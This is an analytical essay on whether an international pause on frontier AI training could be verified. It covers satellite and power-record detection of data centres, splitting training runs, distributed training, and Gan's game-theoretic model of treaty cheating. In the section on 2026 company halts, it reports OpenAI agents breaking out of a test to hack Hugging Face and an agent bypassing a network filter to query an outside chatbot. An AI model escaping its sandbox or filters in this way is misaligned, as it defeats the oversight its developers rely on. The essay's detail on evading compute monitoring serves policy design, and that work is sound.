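Outsiders get an earlier warning if the evader has to build a new site instead of using an existing data centre. Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 2 begins in February 2025, almost eight months before the site reached 280,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimated that on 6 November 2026 its list covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. Most of the rest is probably missing because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and on sites that will reach roughly 100 MW, not because it is hidden. Epoch AI says the many smaller sites could add up to a lot of computing capacity.

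### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, try to establish how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer find it. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival. In their scheme, any group of chips large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. This requires three things:

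- **Preventing escape:** monitored sites must not carry out forbidden work.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** newly made chips must go to monitored sites.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** governments must find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can control monitored sites and new chips even if the threshold falls. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, the authorities can cut off its power. In the worst case, governments could also halt production of new chips, because it depends on a few suppliers. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips.

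Hidden chips are harder to deal with, because the evidence becomes weaker as a site shrinks. If governments control all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. But if that search fails, they will monitor only the chips that others choose to show them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals and found more in them about sites already under control than about finding hidden ones.

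Cooling is the main thing that gives a data centre away to a satellite, and smaller sites need less unusual equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mainly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

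A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look unusual. But 3 percent still means 30,000 of every million smaller buildings have a tower, so an analyst would also have to consider the towers' size. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container and doesn't look unusual from the outside.

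The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from a single small study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, it doesn't show where in that range detection starts to fail. The sample also included only data centres that had already been found, which may be easier to recognise than undiscovered ones.

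Even large sites don't always have visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, which together probably draw more than 10 MW. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as engineers pack more power into each building.

Electricity records are a second source of evidence, because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine could also draw a steady 10 MW, and there are an estimated 335 to 1,325 other data centres of that size. At 1 MW, there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres to check. At 0.1 MW, the site is hard to tell from millions of ordinary businesses. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation,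 which a cheating government has no reason to allow.

Combining methods helps if they fail independently. Suppose that satellite analysis finds 70 percent of sites of a certain size and power records reveal 50 percent. Together they would miss

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

or 15 percent. An owner who is trying to hide will probably try to defeat both methods, though, so the real figure would be higher.

Sensors can also pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, but they have to be close to the building. They can help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, whereas seismic stations can detect a nuclear test with a yield of 500 tonnes even if no one suspected the site beforehand.

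### Chips without a known location

Investigators can also start from sales records and try to locate the chips that were sold. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's estimate that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of them to particular companies but had located only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total, partly because it had examined few sites. Its coverage has since risen to 45 percent, although it now measures computing capacity instead of counting chips.

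Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks. But it is an extreme case, since the missing chips presumably belong to many different owners, and a million of them in one place would need about a gigawatt of power, as much as New Carlisle.

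Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Its figures for China also leave out chips smuggled past American export controls. Some of those chips may appear in the records under an owner who no longer has them, and an investigator who relied on the records would look for them in the wrong country.

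### Deliberate concealment

The 10 MW limit applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. A determined owner can weaken or disguise most of the signs that investigators look for. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training in about five months.

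*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images with inspections of suspicious sites, news reports, and documents from companies that supply data centres with specialised parts. It acknowledges that a hidden site with strong secrecy would be hard to detect with these methods. Evaders are easier to catch while they are still building. Teague and colleagues, who studied data centres on the seabed, found satellites most useful during construction and maintenance.

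A secret data centre also needs builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. But people who know a secret do not always report it, as He Jiankui's colleagues showed, and a smaller site has fewer people who could report it. A government could also staff its site with people who already have security clearances and face prison if they talk.

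Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. They do not examine legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also describe the effect of deliberate concealment as very uncertain, which is the most serious gap for a pause because a government that breaks an agreement will normally try to hide it.

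### Easier to hide than a missile silo

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compared AI agreements with nuclear arms control. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company wrote, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic added that the hardware and other inputs have many uses, and that whoever secretly continues during a pause could take the lead. According to an AFP report carried by Channels TV, the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, but that companies in several countries would all have to stop under rules that everyone could verify.

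The technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE that tracking scattered computing resources, private data centres and research on algorithms is far harder than monitoring "something physical, like nuclear facilities". But private data centres are physical too, unlike ideas for better algorithms, which may leave no physical trace. Critics of a pause have made a narrower argument on internet forums, that a frontier run can look like ordinary cloud computing unless inspectors get very close. This is harder to dismiss, especially if the pause lets companies keep serving customers with existing models.

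Anthropic's comparison with missile silos is right about training runs but would be misleading about the data centres that house them. A frontier data centre is much larger than a silo, so it is easier to find. However, an analyst who finds a silo knows what it is for, while one who finds a data centre may not know whether it is being used for a training run.

The Berkeley professors who defend a pause in Mint accept that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on a single computer. But they expect runs well beyond today's frontier to need huge fleets of chips, and whoever commandeered such a fleet would have to convince the world for months or years that it was doing something else, such as serving customers. A company would find this difficult, because a fleet of that size ought to have customers and revenue to match. A government could claim to be using the chips for its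 own purposes, which would not require customers or revenue.

Both sides may be right, because they have runs of very different sizes in mind. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, 200,000 chips working for three months perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and 500,000 working for two years perform about 10^28. The draft treaty's limit is hundreds to thousands of times lower. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a total above which they would forbid a run. Besides the 10^24 FLOP of Scher and colleagues, one proposal sets 10^25 and two set 10^27. An evader who was willing to spend a year on a run just above the limit would need:

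| Limit on a run | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.08 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 80 MW |

Satellites have a good chance of finding a new 80 MW site unless someone has worked hard to hide it. They have little chance of finding one of 0.8 MW, and almost no chance of finding one of 0.08 MW.

The calculation also works in the other direction. If an evader can keep just under 10,000 chips out of sight, the largest run possible in one year is

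C = 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

Over three years it is almost 4 × 10^26, close to the estimate for Grok 4. Governments that want to enforce a lower limit will need evidence from other sources, such as a thorough count of existing chips. The Berkeley professors warn that countries might not sustain a pause without one.

The longer a pause lasts, the more computing a hidden site can complete. Better methods also reduce how much computing a training run needs, as the Berkeley professors admit. The 10 MW limit applies to power, and the computing that chips perform per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continued for five years, a 10 MW building with the newest chips could do about ten times as much computing as it can now. A pause that also stopped new chips would prevent this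 increase, but people could still find better ways to train models on existing chips.

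## Whether a training run can be divided

Satellite images can reveal a training run only if it fills a large building, and a limit on FLOP applies only to computation that counts as one run. Both safeguards weaken if a developer can split the work. Weapons designers gain little from splitting a test, because no number of tiny explosions will show them how a large one behaves. Training is easier to divide because it already consists of many small adjustments to the weights, each starting from the result of the previous one.

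A developer can stop a training run between stages, or stop on one date and resume on another. It can also spread the computation over many sites, or look for better methods in experiments far smaller than the final run. Rules can close most of these loopholes, but only if they also cover a lot of harmless computing.

### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026 and continued the rest. In July, OpenAI agents (AI models that use software tools on their own) broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (summarised in CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

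OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to find out whether the large run would be safe. The company had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and later restored a more restricted way to run code.

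刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and said the halt would affect later ones. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

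A wider halt followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, the Press Trust of India reported, said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The halt did not cover less capable models. The phrase "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, which uses no tools. The Associated Press called the halt a pause in training the latest models.

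It was reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Customers did not get the model, but OpenAI still had the weights, and shelving a release does not in itself stop a company from using the model in its research.

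Anthropic instead delayed pretraining for at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the relevant paragraph in full. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment (getting it to behave as its developers intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

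Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) confirms that smaller-scale research continued. Sales continued too, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, in the middle of the delay.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a trick. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving more than 100 others. This is some evidence against the reader's suspicion, because a company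 that wanted to spend the delay on post-training would be unlikely to take people off reinforcement learning.

Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, this is good evidence that the schedule changed, but it doesn't show how the chips were used in the meantime.

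Outsiders had the same difficulty with OpenAI's halt in August. Some of the sceptics 刘 quotes suspected that a company might describe a halt as a safety measure when the training run was in fact going badly. A company that stops one stage has a strong incentive to keep its expensive chips busy with another, so a rule against a single stage may change the order of the work more than the amount.

### Adding up the stages

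Pretraining used to take nearly all of a training run's computation, so a limit on pretraining would have covered most of the run. But when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". A ban on pretraining alone would not have restricted that reinforcement learning.

The obvious remedy is to count all the stages together. Here is an invented model under a limit of 10^24 FLOP:

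| Step | FLOP in this step | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning for a customer | 2 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer stays within the rule if each step counts as a separate run, but breaks it partway through reinforcement learning if the steps count together. The count also has to include inference during training, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate the model's attempts at a task before adjusting the weights.

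European law already counts in this way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, which the Act's explanatory text says includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. Anything the same company does to the model afterwards counts as part of that model, so the company can't restart the count by giving the next version a new name. A company that exceeds the threshold may go on training, but it has to assess and reduce the model's risks.

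The guidelines use a different test when one company modifies another's model. The second company takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This threshold sensibly spares the thousands of firms that make small changes from the paperwork, but it would be a very loose limit for a pause. A third of the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 is about 1.7 × 10^26, more than 160 times what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for a whole training run.

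A strict cumulative limit has the opposite fault. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is already over the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, so nobody could train it further, even to remove a dangerous behaviour or to teach it a hospital's terminology. Rule-makers could avoid this with a separate limit for post-training that counts only what developers add after the pause begins. An allowance of 10^22 FLOP, for instance, would let developers add 0.25% to DeepSeek-R1's total. One allowance would have to cover all later training of a model, or developers could claim it again with every update.

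The right size for such an allowance is hard to determine. FLOP are a rough guide to capability in pretraining and a worse one in post-training, where a modest amount of computation can greatly change what a model can do. Scher and colleagues worry that methods that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference might arrive with little warning. A limit low enough to guard against such methods would also stop many useful adaptations.

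### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which they call distillation. The cost depends on what the count includes. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word, and producing text takes about two. Imagine a large model with 10^12 weights that writes 10^11 tokens, and a small model with 10^10 weights that learns from them:

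writing the text = 2 × 10^12 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

training the small model = 6 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

The training accounts for about 3 percent of the total. Under the draft treaty's thresholds, the training alone would need no approval, but the project would need approval and monitoring if the writing of the artificial data were included. Counting artificial data, as the EU does, therefore makes a large difference here.

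Counting the computation used to generate the answers as well as to train the new model on them works well if one company does both. A developer that buys the answers from another company, or finds them on the web, may not know how much computation produced them. The total also leaves out the computation that trained the large model. If a rule included that too, every model trained on a frontier model's answers would exceed the limit before its own training began. Because so much text on the web now comes from AI, such a rule might put almost any new language model over the limit.

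For a pause meant to hold back the frontier, this gap is less serious than it looks from the arithmetic. A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher, so distillation mostly spreads existing abilities. The gap matters more for an agreement meant to keep those abilities from spreading widely. A distilled model can improve on its teacher, though, if developers keep only the answers that pass some test, such as proofs that a computer has checked. This procedure is so close to reinforcement learning that a rule ought to treat the two alike.

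### Stopping and continuing

When a training run uses thousands of chips, some are always failing, so developers save the state of the run at regular intervals. After a breakdown, they continue from the last saved copy, called a checkpoint. The arithmetic is the same whether the interruption lasts an hour or a year.

A limit that restarts with each interruption is therefore worth very little:

5 × 10^26 / 10^24 = 500

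A run the size of Grok 4's would become 500 runs, each exactly at the limit. On the same chips, the series would use as much computation and take as long as one unbroken run.

Rule-makers can prevent this by attaching the count to the model instead of the run. Each new version then inherits the total of the version it started from:

C(total) = C(starting model) + C(added)

This closes the gap in principle, and it also covers most divisions by stage. But it requires a record of the earlier training of every model that anybody trains further. Many developers start from a downloaded model whose makers may never have published how much computation they used. Even the figure for DeepSeek-R1 is an outsider's estimate. An authority would have to assign a figure to such models, and an error of a factor of two could decide whether further training is legal.

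Routine maintenance also uses up the allowance. If a company has a model at 5 × 10^23 FLOP and uses 10^22 a month to keep it up to date, the model will reach the limit of 10^24 after 50 months, even though each month's updates use only 1% of that limit. The company would then have to freeze the model or train a new one from scratch, which would waste a lot of computation with no gain in safety.

### Many small sites

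Dividing a run between places is harder, because the chips have to keep in step. In the usual arrangement, groups of chips work on different parts of the data. Each group calculates how it would adjust the weights, and the groups combine their results before they go on. An adjustment contains one number for every weight. For a model with 10^11 weights and 16 bits per number, that comes to 1.6 × 10^12 bits. A connection of 25 gigabits per second would need at least

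1.6 × 10^12 / (2.5 × 10^10) = 64 seconds

to send it once, and training involves many thousands of steps. Networks inside data centres are much faster, which is one reason why developers put so many chips under one roof.

The draft treaty's original definition of a cluster relied on this obstacle. It counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or networked by their owner to work on a job together. A cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips has to be registered and monitored. The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because data centres have connections that fast and almost no homes or offices do.

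A later paper by their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (9 April 2026), concedes that the treaty had not dealt well enough with training spread over many small sites. The definition already forbade such training, since the sites would be working on one job. But each site would be small enough to need no registration, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny any connection with the others.

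The study behind this conclusion combined a review of published research with a computer simulation. The simulation extrapolates from real experiments with scattered chips to much larger networks, which nobody has yet tried to build. Based on the study, MIRI added a second limit to the definition. A cluster now also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Some chips have more memory relative to their speed than an H100, so a site can now hold fewer of them without registering.

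MIRI claims that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across many sites and requires five times as many sites, which would bring the number into the tens of thousands. It describes the loophole as closed, but that seems too strong, since a government prepared to break a treaty over AI might well pay double.

The number of sites is the better safeguard. Assume, purely for illustration, that each site runs an independent risk of discovery of one in 10,000. The chance that all of them stay hidden is then

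4,000 sites: 0.9999^4,000 ≈ 0.67

20,000 sites: 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.14

or a fall from two in three to one in seven. Technicians would have to visit every site, as MIRI points out, and any of them might talk. On the other hand, finding one site isn't the same as finding the network. Inspectors who discover a room with a dozen chips still have to prove what it belongs to.

All these figures are provisional. MIRI published them in a summary of a forthcoming research report, so outsiders could not check the assumptions, and no one has taken measurements at the scale it simulated. A real network might have problems that small experiments don't reveal. It might also do better than the simulation if methods improve, which is why Scher suggests that an agreement might have to prohibit research on decentralised training too.

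That would be a loss, since such methods could also help universities pool their chips. The registration rule has drawbacks as well. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many companies and university departments can afford, so the rule covers many owners. The memory limit adds still more, because running a large model takes a lot of memory even if nobody intends to train anything.

### Small experiments

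A developer can make progress without large runs by using small ones to look for better methods. About half of the new methods in Barnett's 2025 study came from experiments on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. The draft treaty allows twice as many chips outside monitored sites and requires approval only at ten times as much computation. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

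But many ideas that work at that size do badly in larger models, as the AI researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer said in a 2025 interview. Scher concludes that researchers who want to advance the most capable AI would need more chips, which would make them easier to detect.

The two findings are compatible, because Barnett studied methods that had succeeded. If 100 ideas look promising on eight chips and five of them work in a full-sized model, a later study of that model will find five inventions that took little compute. It will miss the other 95 ideas and the large experiments that showed which ideas worked. A researcher limited to eight chips could have all 100 ideas but would have no good way to tell which five work in a full-sized model.

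But this is more of a problem for someone who wants to build the largest models than for someone who wants the best model within the limit. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a method only has to work at that scale, and it doesn't matter if it fails at one 500 times larger. Developers could test it with permitted runs, some of which would need approval. Small experiments could therefore keep improving the models that a pause allows, even if they did little for larger ones.

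The draft treaty's authors think that these improvements would undermine a fixed limit. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant, the limit L would have to fall just as fast:

L = 10^24 / 3^t

where t is the number of years since the pause began. After two years it would be about 10^23 FLOP, and after a little over four years 10^22, where the draft treaty now begins to require approval. The limit of 16 chips would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor those.

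Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. But that rate comes from years in which companies could test their ideas in ever larger runs. It would probably be lower during a pause, though nobody knows by how much.

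A FLOP limit can't stop small experiments unless it covers nearly every machine that might run one, so the draft treaty restricts the research itself. It concedes that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It would allow work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars and forbid only work that leads towards more capable general AI. The restriction would still affect people who never meant to train a large model. A graduate student's experiment of 10^21 FLOP may look much the same whether it is meant to improve a chatbot or to better understand how chatbots fail.

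AI models can also do some of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI, WPXI reports. A finished model's weights don't change when it designs experiments or writes code for its successor, so the work counts as inference and a limit on training would not cover it.

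Anthropic is trying out a narrow rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule exempts research on safety and security, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research qualifies. Even an honest company will often have trouble making this distinction, because a better way to find a model's mistakes can also be a better way to train the next one.

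## Whether a training run, or a pause in training, can be undone

A training run produces a file of weights, however the developer divides up the run, and the file remains after the chips are used for other work. If someone breaks a pause, the other parties will want that file deleted. They will want to know how soon the next one will appear if the pause collapses.

### What a finished run leaves behind

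A nuclear test destroys the device. Its designers keep the measurements, which show whether the design works, but they still have to build the weapons. A biology experiment can leave behind an organism and a method. A training run produces a finished model, which its owner can start using the same day.

A model with 10^12 weights, at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Copying it over a connection of 25 gigabits per second takes at least

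1.6 × 10^13 / (2.5 × 10^10) = 640 seconds

or about 11 minutes, even if the training took months. A developer that holds every copy can delete the model completely, though it has to remember the backups, the checkpoints and the copies in each data centre that serves customers. After a theft or a public release, nobody can recall the model, because nobody knows how many copies exist. A released model is also easier to use than a published experiment. Readers of the bird flu papers still needed a laboratory and the skill to repeat the work, whereas someone who downloads a model needs only enough chips to run it.

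The staff also remember which data and settings worked, so they could skip the failed experiments if they trained the model again. They would still have to repeat the computation, which for a run of Grok 4's size takes about five months on 100,000 chips. Deleting a model therefore delays a developer determined to rebuild it by roughly the length of the run.

In this respect, finishing a training run is more like building a weapon than testing one, because it gives the developer the very model a training ban is meant to prevent. A state that breaks the test ban only learns something about its bombs. The developer can also copy its model for almost nothing, whereas each additional bomb needs more plutonium or uranium.

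A developer doesn't know exactly what it has built until it evaluates the model. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the release over safety concerns. A training run is therefore partly a test, with a result that its designers can't fully predict. This uncertainty should not reassure outsiders much, because a developer can evaluate a model in private, on a small fraction of the chips that trained it, and can begin with checkpoints before the run ends. A state with an untested warhead has to risk a detectable explosion to find out what the warhead can do. Banning evaluations would make matters worse, since developers also use them to find dangers.

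Checkpoints complicate enforcement too. If inspectors halt a run after 80 percent of its computation, the developer already has a usable model, probably somewhat weaker than the one it planned. The inspectors have to find and delete the saved copies as well as stop the chips.

### How fast training restarts

If the chips and staff are still in place, a developer can resume a paused run almost at once by loading the last checkpoint. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run ten days after announcing that it was on hold. By comparison, the Pentagon estimated in 2002 that preparing a US nuclear test would take 24 to 36 months. The bird flu laboratories needed only weeks to resume work, but they had kept their staff, which laboratories without funding often can't do.

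A checkpoint is most useful after a short pause. After two or three years, a developer would probably prefer to start a new run with better methods. No company has resumed frontier training after a pause that long, so nobody knows how much skill a team would lose.

Restarting takes much longer if the pause has removed the chips or closed the data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses construction times as a guide to how much notice a state should give before leaving an AI agreement. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned time for one that draws a gigawatt is 12 months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice and certification that the departing state cannot resume the forbidden work. Few governments would agree to a treaty whose main obligation still bound them after they left.

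*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that when an agreement has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse can use its last months to prepare for faster development. They might order chips, hire researchers and plan the first run in detail. To prevent this, the agreement would have to restrict preparation too, which the negotiators of the nuclear test ban decided not to attempt.

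### What builds up during a pause

A pause on training runs doesn't stop factories from making chips. Each new generation also does more for the same money, about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continued through a three-year pause, along with the threefold yearly gain from better methods, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall by a factor of

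(1.3 × 3)³ ≈ 59

so a run that cost $100 million at the start would cost about $1.7 million at the end.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how a shortage of computation for experiments would slow the gain from better methods, with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the factor by which better methods multiply the effect of each FLOP of training, E is the computation available for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The percentage growth of A falls as A rises, because ideas become harder to find, unless E rises enough to compensate. If, for illustration, β is 1 and a pause freezes E when methods are improving threefold a year, then after three years A would be about 4.3 times its value at the start of the pause, instead of the 27 times that continued threefold growth would give. The equation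 leaves out researchers, human or artificial, and assumes that only computation limits progress.

By contrast, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that limits on the size of runs are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically, though a limit set at a tenth to a hundredth of the computation used in frontier runs in 2025 might. The two papers are more compatible than they seem, because a company under a strict limit on each run can still carry out thousands of small experiments, so E stays large unless the rule also covers the total number of chips.

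Developers that keep serving customers also collect data on which answers people accept and where the model fails. They can use this data in the next round of training.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response time

This growth matters most if one side cheats. In November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of two rival countries that agree to pause. One is six months ahead of the other, and both are working towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

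The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. In the model, diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. With u at 3.9 and δ at 0.13, T is about 12 months, twice the six-month lead. The follower needs longer than six months because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. A leader that pauses alone therefore has about a year before its rival overtakes it.

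Now suppose both countries pause. They stop improving their most capable systems and continue research on safety, so the gap between them stays the same. But computing capacity doubles every six months, and in the model, quadrupling the computation doubles the speed of research. If the follower secretly starts to advance on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time.

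Monitoring can discover it, but only by chance and at a price. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time. If cheats who are caught end up in a race, and p is the chance of catching one in time, then keeping the agreement pays if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), so p ≥ 0.32

If discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 0.32, m × w has to be at least 0.383. In the first month of the pause, when w is 12, a rate of about one discovery every 31 months is enough, and the required rate rises as w shrinks.

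Each country pays 27m for monitoring and gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 points by cooperating instead of racing. It will therefore accept an m of at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The shortest workable response time is then

w = 0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

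That date moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the model's range |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
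| The follower has as much computing capacity as the leader | Never |

Gan chose the points and the cost of monitoring for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values behind them. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The resulting figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. "Supportable" means only that neither country would gain by cheating while the other complies. Racing remains a possible outcome throughout, and at the minimum level of monitoring a country that cheats still has a 68 percent chance of success.

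The model also assumes that a leader loses its strategic position if it is overtaken, even briefly. Yet in Gan's own simulation of a 36-month pause, a leader that ignores the breach and restarts on schedule still reaches the final level first. The model also leaves out false alarms, though the Lop Nor dispute shows how much trouble an ambiguous signal can cause. The paper is an unreviewed preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and takes responsibility for the result.

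The direction of the effect is more believable than the date. But the effect depends on computing capacity growing during the pause, so a pause that held the number of chips constant would remove most of it.

### Defining a pause by breakout time

Since the response time matters so much, governments could write the pause around it. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 worked in roughly this way. It let Iran enrich uranium but aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough for one bomb. Enrichment takes a known amount of work, so in simplified form

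breakout time = work remaining / rate of work

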